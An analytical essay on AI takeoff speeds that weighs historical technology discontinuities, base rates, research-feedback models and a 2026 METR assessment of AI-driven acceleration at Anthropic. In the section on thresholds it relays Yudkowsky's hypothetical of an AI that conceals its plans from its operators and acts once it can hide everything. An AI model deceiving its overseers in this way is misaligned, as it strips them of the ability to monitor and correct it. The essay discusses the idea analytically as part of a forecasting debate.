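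A poor first version may also improve quickly. Korzekwa found that progress often speeds up after a major advance, because the first version leaves many easy improvements to make. Before 1945, the intensity of the brightest artificial light doubled about every ten years. After the laser was invented in 1960, it doubled about every six months for more than 15 years. Surgeons were using lasers on eyes within 18 months of the invention. Grace noticed a similar pattern in the larger set of cases. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace considered this a quick observation that needed checking, but it supports Yudkowsky's objection that we can't infer from a first system's weakness how long it will stay weak.

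### Why did nuclear weapons matter at once?

Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States destroyed two Japanese cities with nuclear weapons in August 1945. Over about a thousand years, chemists had improved explosives from half as powerful as the same weight of TNT to about twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

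The first nuclear weapons did not clearly give more explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimated that one more bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests raises the figure to about $111,000. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920. The comparison is rough because that price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a sudden gain in cost-effectiveness.

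Theories of smooth progress make their strongest predictions about measures like cost-effectiveness, so nuclear weapons are less of an exception to those theories than they first appear. But someone who had correctly predicted a smooth trend in explosive power per dollar would still have failed to foresee a weapon that let one aircraft destroy a city.

The first nuclear weapons were also crude by later standards. According to Korzekwa, some weapons had about a thousand times as much energy for their weight by 1960. So the first nuclear weapons fit the claim that first versions are weak compared with their successors, but not the claim that first versions have little effect.

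Unlike aircraft and electric power, nuclear weapons received heavy investment before the first one was tested. The Wright brothers could build a poor aircraft cheaply, and most of the investment in aviation came afterwards. The Manhattan Project cost between $20 billion and $26 billion in 2014 dollars before its first test, and about 90 per cent of that went on building factories and producing the nuclear material. Korzekwa also thinks the project skipped the usual weak first version because of its aims. The scientists needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and with very little material to spare, so they solved many of the practical problems before their first test. Without that pressure, it would probably have been easier for them to build a test device that was useless as a weapon.

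Spending on nuclear weapons rose suddenly because the idea was new. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* notes that a few years before the weapons were used, even most physicists did not think they were possible. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that scientists discovered the possibility after nuclear weapons were already worth building, so government spending went from almost nothing to an enormous amount.

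AI Impacts attributes most of the jump in explosive power to nuclear reactions releasing far more energy than chemical ones. A nuclear explosion also needs a minimum amount of material, which ruled out a tiny first version. Nuclear weapons faced little of the delay that slowed electric motors, because the United States already had bombers that could carry them, and one government could decide to use them without waiting for thousands of firms to rebuild their factories.

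The Manhattan Project is compatible with Christiano's rule about large groups, since it was probably far bigger than any earlier research on explosives. But it is harder to reconcile with the general claim that prototypes have low impact, because the investment that usually follows a prototype came before the first atomic bomb. Korzekwa suggests that a state effort costing billions could likewise make the first version of an important new AI capability a major global risk.

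### Weaknesses in the evidence

AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps, so its cases can't show how often jumps happen in technology generally. It found a large and robust jump in 12 of the 38 trends (32 per cent), and the researchers treat this share as roughly an upper limit for similar trends. The true share could be higher, because they looked at only part of the history of some trends and may have missed jumps.

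Selection is also a problem for Korzekwa's claim, because most of the technologies behind it first attracted attention as possible jumps. Korzekwa did not analyse counterexamples statistically, and puts the chance that at least one of the post's four proposed patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 per cent. Testing the claim about prototypes properly would require a random sample of first versions and a measure of each one's early impact on the world. AI Impacts' sample was not random, and it mostly measures technical records.

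Data from before about 1800 are often poor. Two little-known eighteenth-century cotton gins each look like a jump of more than a thousand years of progress, but the researchers may not know about earlier machines. Grace expected further work to change many details and thought it could add or remove one or two of the ten main events, but would have been surprised by a change of more than three.

The choice of measure and curve can matter even more. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing steadily or exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead on a curve that rises ever more steeply, which fits the records of naval ships better. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* used the ship's length instead and got 41 years, the time until somebody built a longer one. In Sempere's study of the time needed to travel around the Earth,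 Yuri Gagarin's 1961 orbit was only one year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if each halving of the time counts equally.

Measuring jumps in years of progress can also hide sudden changes when a field is moving fast. A hundred-year jump is only a doubling if an ability doubles every century, but a ten-year jump is a gain of about a thousandfold if it doubles every year. At that rate, a computing technology could improve tenfold overnight, with serious consequences, and still be only a little over three years ahead of its trend. The absence of large jumps in a field like AI would not rule out changes that people would find very sudden.

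### Sempere's survey

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that nobody had made with jumps in mind. The 50 technologies came from Wikipedia's histories of technology and ranged from aviation and printing to roller coasters and condoms. Sempere read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity in their history, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 per cent, had a possible jump that was big.

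Sempere later raised this 24 per cent figure against the 5 per cent that people kept mentioning in the 2021 conversations. It is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks jumps hardly ever happen. But it is the chance of a big jump at some point in a technology's whole history, while the argument about AI is mostly about a jump around the time AI reaches human level.

Sempere guessed that AI has a 30 per cent chance of ever having a large and robust jump, and that if it is the kind of technology that has one, the chance in each year is about 2 per cent. The chance of a jump in any particular ten years is then 0.3 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 5.5 per cent. So the survey is much closer to the gradualists' figure than it first seems, although Sempere noted that these rates might hold only while humans are doing the research.

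The judgements behind the survey were also quick and personal. Sempere warned that someone interested in jumps might see too many, and assumed that closer investigation would confirm only a third of the big ones as large and robust, or 4 of the 50. A commenter from AI Impacts found eight technologies that were on both lists. Sempere had marked seven as plausible big jumps and the other as a possible medium one. AI Impacts had confirmed jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. The commenter added that some categories, such as robotics, are so broad that a jump somewhere inside them would not be surprising.

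A technology can count as a big jump in this survey even if its first version had little effect. Sempere counts the Wright brothers' work as a big jump because they progressed so much faster than anyone else, though their aircraft had little effect on transport for years. The MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern chips possible, is another possible big jump, and Sempere acknowledges that it was worse than the existing kind during its first years. A gradualist could accept that both were big jumps and still say that early prototypes have low impact.

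### Growth before the Industrial Revolution

The two apparent exceptions to the pattern in Christiano's four-year test also rest on little data. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) used estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of which came from the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For the earlier exception, the doubling between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, AI Impacts had very few figures for judging whether a previous doubling was likely. Output had grown by about $0.6 billion over 15,000 years near the end of the preceding period. A doubling required growth of $1.8 billion, which at that rate would have taken about 45,000 years, far longer than the 24,000 the pattern allows.

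The researchers found no exception after 3000 BC, so even the Industrial Revolution followed a slower doubling of output, like the one Christiano expects before AI's fastest growth. Output also doubled in the three centuries after 1300, which was nearly an exception because it had not doubled over the 1,200 years before that. But it had doubled over an earlier period of 1,200 years or less that ended by 1200, and it had fallen between 1100 and 1300.

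The earlier exception seems to coincide with the beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC. World output still took thousands of years to double, but if the estimates are right, this was enough to break the pattern because growth had been much slower before. The first farmers could therefore break the pattern without having a large effect on the world.

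## How much should that history count when the technology is general AI?

Bensinger doubted that studying ships, bridges and explosives could teach anyone much about general AI. He and Shah argued about this in late September 2021, when Christiano and colleagues held a follow-up to the main debate. Shah asked him to suppose that new discoveries in a great many fields hardly ever have a large effect right away. They disagreed about what this would imply for AI.

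Bensinger conceded that human history is more like a well-designed game, in which each new level brings a modest advantage, than one full of cheat codes that each make their finder emperor until the other players learn them. He thought everyone in the discussion would agree. But he argued that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, in humans, so he couldn't see how anyone could call a sudden, powerful general AI "bonkers" and give it a probability of 5 per cent. He would have understood someone who gave it 25 per cent and thought Yudkowsky overconfident.

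### The argument step by step

Bensinger's case has five steps.

1. The effect of a new technology depends on how it works.
2. Impact is a human category and not a physical property, so no physical mechanism makes the first versions of unrelated technologies equally weak.
3. The small effects of the first steam engine and the first telescope therefore tell us almost nothing about the first general AI.
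4. Humans are a much closer example. They can do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither existed in the environment in which they evolved.
5. Forecasters should therefore estimate the effect of the first general AI from what they know about human reasoning and about existing AI systems.

Shah accepted that an undiscovered physical fact can still surprise an efficient market, but he thought Bensinger had dismissed the other technologies too quickly. He added five more steps in his reply.

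6. If discoveries rarely have large immediate effects in field after field, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows what it is.
7. Without further information, we should expect that reason to apply to AI as well, which gives a sudden large effect a probability of about 5 per cent.
8. Specific facts about a technology can change this figure a great deal.
9. Nobody has yet pointed to such a fact about general AI, which may just be existing AI scaled up.
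10. The probability therefore stays near 5 per cent.

Shah got the 5 per cent by supposing, rather than measuring, that nuclear weapons were the one technology in twenty with a large immediate effect. It happens to be close to the 5.5 per cent per decade that follows from Sempere's guesses about AI.

### The bomb, the bookshop and the skeleton

Bensinger imagined an alien telling someone in 1800 that totally new physics will let people build bombs that can destroy at least a city. He asked how likely such a bomb would be to also ignite the atmosphere, or destroy the Earth in some other way. He argued that anyone who dismisses sudden superhuman AI because nothing so important has happened before would have to dismiss that danger too. He thought this would be plainly wrong, because the answer depends on physics that nobody in 1800 knew, and the sizes of past ships and buildings would be almost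 no help. He allowed that a clever person might have found some reason to suspect that the Earth would survive, but not enough to be confident.

Bensinger also asked who would build the bomb. He thought a lone inventor sounds absurd mostly because the idea that any weapon could destroy a city sounds absurd. Once the alien has confirmed that one could, a lone inventor is only moderately less likely than a government. The atomic bomb needed a huge project because it required rare materials and a great deal of engineering. If it had been easier to make, somebody might have built one quietly, much as Andrew Wiles worked in secret for seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem.

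Shah said that in 1800 he would have started at about 5 per cent and raised the figure on hearing "totally new physics". He agreed that new physics made the history of other technologies harder to use, but he wouldn't have discarded it completely. Without new physics, he saw no reason to move from 5 per cent. Nobody would expect anything special to happen the first time a conventional bomb was big enough to demolish a football stadium. He asked why human-level intelligence should be a more special threshold than that, and said that much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky was about whether general AI involves anything comparable to totally new physics.

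Bensinger replied that he wasn't relying on mysterious physics, because humans already exist. He said a better comparison would be an alien who says that the bomb will use processes like those in the Sun. Shah pointed out that this helps only if people in 1800 could tell that the Sun wasn't an ordinary fire. He also warned that mentioning the Sun at all suggests an unfamiliar process, and he thought that "processes like those in the human brain" has the same effect on people thinking about AI.

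The real history of research on the Sun shows what kind of fact would satisfy Shah. Physicists once calculated how long the Sun could have shone on energy from gravitational collapse, and the result was shorter than the age of the Earth that geologists had correctly inferred from rocks. So there was good evidence of an unknown source of energy well before anyone could explain it.

Bensinger's other illustration is a shopper who walks into a bookshop and worries that it won't have the book they want, because most shops don't sell books. The shopper already knows it is a bookshop, so the share of all shops that sell books no longer matters. Bensinger thought it equally pointless to ask how often technologies in general take over the world once we know that somebody is "inventing a new human".

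Shah gave the example of Alice, a real person about whom we know only that she has a home in the United States. A random sentence generator produces the claim that she has a fake skeleton hidden there. We can reasonably give this less than a 10 per cent chance, although our only evidence is about other people's homes. We should raise that figure a little if we learn that Alice loves Halloween, and a lot if we learn that she runs a haunted house every year. Shah thought we were in the same position with AI, and that nobody had yet given him evidence comparable to the haunted house.

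### From 5 per cent to 34 per cent

The same calculation can describe all three illustrations. It starts from a base rate, which is how often something happens in a chosen class of comparable cases. It then uses a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable some evidence is if one view is true than if the other is.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 400 technologies had a large effect immediately, which is Shah's one in twenty, and that 10 of those 20 involved totally new physics, as did 19 of the other 380. New physics was then ten times as common among the sudden cases (50 per cent against 5 per cent), so the likelihood ratio is ten. Of the 29 technologies that involved new physics, 10 had a large effect immediately, or about 34 per cent.

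We can get the same answer from odds. A chance of one in twenty is odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by ten gives 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29. Other likelihood ratios give these results:

| Likelihood ratio | Probability of a sudden large effect, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 6.3 | 25% |
| 10 | 34% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 171 | 90% |

Shah's ratio for AI was close to one. Reaching the 25 per cent that Bensinger would have found understandable requires a ratio of about six. Bensinger had the impression that Yudkowsky was about 90 per cent confident, which would require a ratio of 171.

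The same calculation works for the bookshop. Suppose one shop in a hundred sells books, half of those have the title, and no other shop does. A random shop then has a 0.5 per cent chance of having it, and a bookshop has a 50 per cent chance, so learning that the shop sells books has a likelihood ratio of 199. When Bensinger says that "the base rate just goes out the window", he means in effect that the evidence is strong enough to swamp it.

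Forecasters also disagree about the base rate, but this matters less. Even Sempere's 24 per cent, which covers a technology's whole history, would make the starting odds only six times higher than Shah's, whereas the likelihood ratios in dispute range from one to well over a hundred.

I think the bookshop example illustrates well how evidence can overwhelm a base rate, but is a poor guide to the ratio in this case. Humans are strong evidence that machines able to do science will have enormous effects. Christiano agrees that they will, but disputes that the first such machine will be far ahead of the machines just before it. Humans' effect on the world is much weaker evidence about the size of that gap, because a slightly less capable machine might also have enormous effects.

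### What could bridges and AI have in common?

Bensinger is right that no physical law keeps first versions weak, but people working on very different technologies may develop them in similar ways. In the earlier discussion among Christiano and colleagues, Cotra said that the AI Impacts investigation rests only on the assumption that humans are trying hard to improve both bridges and AI, not on much structural similarity between the two. She described it as a study of how often somebody making that effort finds an idea that makes a large difference.

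Bensinger himself had suggested another possible connection. If the principles behind things were generally easy to discover and exploit, we would expect more world-shaking inventions and a more powerful general AI. The world seems harder to understand and exploit than that, so we might expect general AI to be less powerful, even if it has a secret ingredient. Ngo agreed, though he thought he held this view less strongly than Christiano did, and added that competition may be another thing that fields share. Either explanation could be the unknown reason in Shah's argument.

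Ngo later listed three ways in which historical examples could be informative.

The laws of statistics apply in many different fields, and these fields might also share deep similarities that nobody understands yet. Ngo thought this was possible, although he found Bensinger's argument against it fairly compelling.

History is also evidence about human effort and insight. Ngo argued that if great leaps of insight are rare, and one path to general AI doesn't need them, people are more likely to take that path. Bensinger answered that this wouldn't have helped anyone estimate the power of an atomic bomb. Whether the path to the bomb is easy or hard, the size of the explosion depends on nuclear physics. He is right about the explosion, but that doesn't settle whether weaker versions come first, because an easy path will attract more people, who are likely to build some weaker systems along the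 way. Shah agreed with Bensinger's answer overall, but thought Ngo's point still applied.

Finally, history might reveal mistakes that forecasters tend to make. Ngo suggested that people usually overestimate how different a new technology is from older ones, and may be doing so with general AI. Bensinger thought this was probably true of first versions but wasn't sure. He would rather attempt even a very uncertain physics calculation than weigh one possible bias against another. The evidence for the bias Ngo suggested is also mixed, since Grace found large jumps more common than she had expected.

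So I think step 3 is too strong. The history of other technologies is some evidence about how people search for improvements, and therefore about how large a step they are likely to take at once. It is much weaker evidence about what a given step makes possible.

### Hindsight and Steve Jobs

Yudkowsky's broader complaint was that gradualists can explain almost anything once they know how it turned out. He compared Christiano and Shulman to people at the dawn of humanity who study how high various species fly to work out how surprising it would be if one left the atmosphere. He allowed that trends are sometimes useful. If a quantity has long followed a steady curve, and we know what will happen at a certain level, we can predict that event when the level is close.

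Yudkowsky used Steve Jobs's failure to find a successor as good as himself to challenge the view that every leading AI project will have close rivals. He argued that anyone who holds this view should, before knowing the result, have expected Jobs to find one. Jobs could even have hoped to find someone better, because he could search much more widely and offer far more than anyone could when he first became involved with Apple. A successful founder told Yudkowsky that he would gladly pay $100 million for someone who could do 80 per cent of what he did.

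Yudkowsky expected gradualists to reply that their view had never applied to people. He said a sceptic might compare this to claiming that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, when part of identifying a Heady occasion is checking how the coin landed.

The example is shaky. When Ngo asked for a source, Yudkowsky said he was relying on his memory of what a colleague, Nick Beckstead, had told him. Ngo also noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy under Jobs's successor, Tim Cook. Karnofsky suggested a simpler explanation for such gaps: people who enter a field early often keep an edge over more talented people who arrive later.

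Christiano answered that expecting a technology's future to resemble its past was about as simple as a rule could be, and that he treats markets and elections the same way. He added that Yudkowsky must be making nearly the same dull predictions as everyone else about batteries, solar panels and microscopes, since their ordinary progress doesn't astonish him each year. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky must have some special reason for expecting general AI to be different, and he wanted to argue about that reason.

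This answers the charge of hindsight as long as gradualists say in advance which quantities they expect to change smoothly. Christiano had done so by naming the measures that people care about and track. Nobody tracks the quality of the best available replacement for Steve Jobs, so his prediction doesn't cover it. But Yudkowsky's complaint is fair against the looser slogan that prototypes have low impact, because its defenders can wait to see what happens and then decide which system was the prototype.

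### Does general AI still need something new?

Shah guessed that general AI would not involve anything like totally new physics, and he was more confident of this if it was coming soon. Christiano had said that if adding more layers to existing networks stopped working, and a clever idea then made "crazy stuff happen", that would count against such a guess and generally favour Yudkowsky's view.

So far, the success of language models has favoured Shah. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), Scott Alexander lists the landmark discoveries that led to them, from neural networks in the 1950s, through modern deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017, to training with human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Only the last two came after the debate. Alexander argues that people who say AI needs a "new paradigm" should say how big a change they mean. One the size of step-by-step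 reasoning might take a few years, while a replacement for neural networks could take much longer.

Yudkowsky, who thought general AI still needed at least one big insight, said in 2021 that there had been none that big since researchers learned to train deep networks without the signals inside them exploding or dying out. Either human feedback and step-by-step reasoning don't meet that standard, and AI has advanced a lot since 2021 without a big insight, or at least one does, and a big insight has arrived without immediately transforming the world.

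Deep learning fits his argument poorly. He acknowledged that its central insight took time to have an effect, and that it needed many smaller inventions to keep working in ever deeper networks. He didn't think those smaller inventions, except possibly the transformer, had immediately brought their inventors huge gains in ability. Even if general AI needs another insight of that size, this history suggests that the insight could take years to have an effect.

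Steven Byrnes disagrees, though in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. He can think of only a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. But he offers the kind of specific fact that Shah had asked for. He argues that the human cortex is a more or less uniform learning system, and that the whole brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in a fairly small genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets with that one design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, and simulations based on current theories of it are toys. Byrnes concludes that there is a much more powerful way of learning that researchers haven't found.

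Byrnes guesses that a system using this method could reach human level on something like one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computing power developers were using to train language models in 2022. If he is right about how little computing power the brain needs, the gap between brains and language models would be AI's equivalent of the puzzle about the Sun's age. The gap would show that a better method exists, but not that language models can't also reach general AI. Byrnes says he believes they can't, but he doesn't argue for that in the post.

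Byrnes also argues that a simple idea can take people a long time to find. He says researchers were confused for decades about how to reason about cause and effect until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple and elegant framework.

Other researchers think something is missing. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, favours systems that predict a compressed, abstract description of the world instead of individual words or pixels. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever see models' inability to keep learning after training as a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says some evidence points the other way. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual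 learn* noted that language models can already leave themselves written notes, such as where to look first the next time a similar bug appears.

A new method wouldn't necessarily have a sudden effect, either. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1* replied that many of Christiano's original arguments apply just as well to AI that isn't based on language models. The new method would have to compete with language models that have already had years of investment, and it might perform worse at first, as the MOSFET did against older transistors. Byrnes's case for a sudden effect depends heavily on his estimate, which he presents as a guess, that going from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 person-years of research. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* assumes millions of person-years.

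The example of 400 technologies can serve as a rough guide. In it, the probability of a sudden large effect was 34 per cent with new physics and 2.7 per cent without it (10 cases out of 371). Someone who thinks there is an even chance that general AI needs something comparably new should therefore put the probability of a sudden large effect at about 19 per cent. If the success of language models persuades them that the chance of needing something new is only one in ten, their estimate should be about 6 per cent. If they also agree with Byrnes that a new method would very probably have a sudden effect, and raise the 34 per cent to 90, their estimate is still only about 11 per cent, because they think a new method is unlikely to be needed.

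## Could a small gain in ability produce a large jump in effect?

The estimates so far are based on sudden effects that result from a new discovery. AI could also have a sudden effect without one, if it improves steadily past a point where its consequences start to grow much faster.

Yudkowsky's favourite example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction dies away if k is below one and grows if k is above one.

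Suppose a pile starts with a million neutrons. If k is 0.999, about 45 are left after 10,000 generations (1,000,000 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). If k is 1.001, there are about 22 billion. A 0.2 per cent increase in k makes the final number of neutrons nearly 500 million times larger. Yudkowsky points out that an almost critical pile did exist before the first critical one, but only by about an hour.

The two piles diverge slowly, though. After 100 generations they contain about 905,000 and 1,105,000 neutrons, and how abrupt the change looks to a person depends on how long a generation lasts. Fermi's team could also predict when their pile would go critical by measuring how neutron levels rose as they added layers. A pile below the threshold multiplies a steady supply of stray neutrons by 1/(1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. AI researchers have no agreed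 equivalent of k. When Christiano proposed measuring the speed of AI progress in 2021, Yudkowsky asked what would even go on the vertical axis.

Some thresholds lie in an AI's surroundings rather than its design. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, an AI that can hide 95 per cent of its plans from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, but once it is certain it can hide everything, it has no reason to wait. A slight improvement in its ability completely changes its behaviour. Christiano accepts that human choices could have a similar effect. He thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. A commenter who defended gradualism agreed that anyone who knows of a critical threshold should predict a jump there, but thought such thresholds were rare and that AI had none.

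### Did something click in human evolution?

Evolution has produced general intelligence once, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who took part in the 2021 conversations, summarised how the two sides explain it. On one account, evolution was gradually improving the brains of early humans and their relatives when a core of general reasoning suddenly emerged, which eventually let people build spaceships. On the other account, brains only passed a threshold that let culture accumulate from one generation to the next, and people could build spaceships because of that accumulated culture.

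Yudkowsky argues that a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in effect. Chimpanzees, he says, have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design but far less than 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world. Natural selection adds only a few genes at a time. It selected people for chipping hand-axes and outwitting each other, yet the same brains could also build nuclear power stations. He concludes that some small change in design must open up a great many abilities at once.

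Christiano replies in "Takeoff Speeds" that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness. Selection smoothly improves the traits it selects for, but other traits can change abruptly. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expects it to rise smoothly. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because it gives a reason why AI might develop differently from humans without showing that it will. That is a fair reply to the argument about selection, but Christiano also has an argument about speed.

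Christiano thinks early humans were clever enough to take off over a few hundred thousand years, and that evolution needed roughly that long to improve their minds noticeably. A cleverer successor would have taken over the world instead if culture had accumulated more slowly, and a less clever ancestor would have done so first if it had accumulated faster. Culture therefore overtook evolution at about the point when the two were equally fast. He holds this view less firmly than his view of AI, since natural selection was not directed at producing a takeoff.

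His claim that GPT-3 could already improve itself rests on the same reasoning. If GPT-3 were left alone, its computers would break before it worked out how to repair them. A somewhat better AI could keep its computers running and slowly improve, but people would meanwhile be building better AI much faster. So the threshold that matters is where AI improves itself faster than human civilisation can improve AI, which is far above the threshold for improving itself at all. Christiano asked why AI should overtake people only when it can double its ability in ten seconds, and not when it can do so in about a year, which is roughly how long people take to double it.

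Suppose people add one unit of AI ability a year, and AI adds another 0.1 units a year for each unit of ability it already has. Total progress is 1.9 units a year when ability is 9, 2 when it is 10, and 2.1 when it is 11. AI contributes as much as people do when ability reaches 10, but total progress doesn't jump at that point.

Yudkowsky replied that smoothness of this kind may not last long enough to matter. People went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is very short by evolutionary standards. He thought the equivalent period for AI might be a month or an hour.

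The human case shows that a modest biological change can have an immense effect, whichever account is right. It is weaker evidence of how suddenly AI would have one. People with modern anatomy have existed for roughly 300,000 years and lived by hunting and gathering for more than nine-tenths of that time. Early humans also had no older civilisation to compete with, whereas AI has to outpace one that already has science and is working hard on AI. Tallinn suggested that the two sides should ask whether AI will depend on human culture for at least a decade or soon learn to work directly from physics. The slowness of people and their institutions will hold AI back less if it depends on them less.

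### How research feedback works

Research feedback is the loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. The important number in the simplest model is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is the amount of AI work that a fixed stock of chips can do.

While people do the research, better software doesn't add to the research effort. Once AI does all of it, each doubling of software efficiency also doubles the amount of research done each month. But each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, because the easier improvements have already been made, so it takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. Every doubling therefore takes the same time if r is one, and less time than the one before if r is above one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

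| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to a 32-fold gain | Time to a 1,024-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 44 months | 148 months |
| 1 | 1 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 | 23 months | 35 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |

So r has a threshold at one, as k does in a reactor, but crossing it changes little at first. The second doubling takes 7.1 months if r is 0.8 and 5.2 months if it is 1.25. Someone watching only the first year would struggle to tell the two apart, although the higher value leads to a runaway process. To estimate r, researchers have to find out how quickly improvements get harder. For example, if the next doubling took a hundred times as much effort after ten doublings, r would be about 1.5.

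The model leaves out compute for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and a million extra researchers can't make a training run finish sooner. Economists describe such bottlenecks with a number called ρ. Suppose research depends equally on labour, L, and on compute, K, both of which start at 1. Research output is then (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), or the square root of L × K when ρ is zero. A more negative ρ means that labour is a worse substitute for compute. If compute stays fixed, extra labour has these effects:

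| Research labour | Output if ρ = 0 | Output if ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much | 2.8 times | 2.2 times |
| 100 times as much | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 1 million times as much | 1,000 times | 4.0 times |

With ρ at −0.5, no amount of AI labour can raise output more than fourfold until the company gets more chips or finds ways to run its experiments on less compute. Better software may reduce the compute those experiments need, so the cap isn't necessarily permanent.

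The same arithmetic applies to bottlenecks within a researcher's day. In July, the AI evaluation group METR (2026) considered what an eightfold rise in code output at the AI company Anthropic would mean for research. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, the formula with ρ at zero implies they are now only 2.83 times as productive. All the models METR tried gave a figure above two. METR assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

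### Davidson's model and its successors

Tom Davidson's January 2023 model, which produced the three-year path from 20 per cent of jobs to all of them, combines research feedback with rising investment and better hardware. It counts a job as one AI can do once AI is capable enough, although companies would still have to adapt the AI and give it equipment.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson's model ranks AI systems by effective compute, meaning the computing power used to train them, adjusted for better software. Training GPT-4 took about 10²⁴ operations, and the median estimate for human-level AI was 10³⁵. Davidson guessed that AI able to do all jobs would need between 10 and a billion times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them, most likely about 10,000 times. The full model had 16 main parameters and 50 others. Davidson ran it many times with different plausible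 values, and in the median run AI could do everything by 2043.

A worked example in the same review shows why the last stretch is so fast. If 20,000 good researchers double software efficiency every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Suppose a doubling is a hundred times harder by the time general AI arrives, and so takes 4 million researcher-years. Training an AI needs far more compute than running one, so a developer could use a tenth of its training compute to run 100 million copies. They would do 4 million researcher-years of work in about two weeks, which the example rounds up to a month. This assumes that the copies can work in parallel without waiting for experiments. When Scott Alexander tried different settings for the review, he found the explosion hard to remove, but it disappeared if he made parallel work nearly useless or bottlenecks very severe.

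Davidson's model assumed that investors would recognize AI's importance around 2034, which Alexander already thought was much too late in 2023. The mistake doesn't refute the three-year figure, since the length of the takeoff doesn't depend only on that date, but it does show that the model could be detailed and still rely on a bad guess.

Later models have kept the feedback loop, including two that Ajeya Cotra mentions on Planned Obsolescence. One, Epoch AI's GATE, measures takeoff by world output, as Christiano did. In the other, from the AI Futures Project, AI's mental abilities grow rapidly but smoothly. Cotra herself measures takeoff by physical technology. If that lags behind AI's mental abilities, the same takeoff can look gradual to an AI company and sudden to everyone else.

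### Is the loop already running?

Until recently these models had little data on AI's contribution to AI research. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

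METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

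METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If so, AI was adding about 70 per cent to the old pace (0.8 × 0.9). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80 per cent estimate.

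The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offered a different explanation, that OpenAI and Anthropic each got the same single boost from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic got it later. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic's roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Nobody credits AI coding assistants with the 2024 boost, because they weren't good enough then. The lower figure that METR got when it included all developers fits nostalgebraist's explanation, although METR suggested others, such as that the scores understated how good Anthropic's older models were.

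dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well. The difference matters because a single boost leads to a new, steady pace, whereas progress in a feedback loop with r above one keeps speeding up. One year of data after the change isn't enough to tell which is happening.

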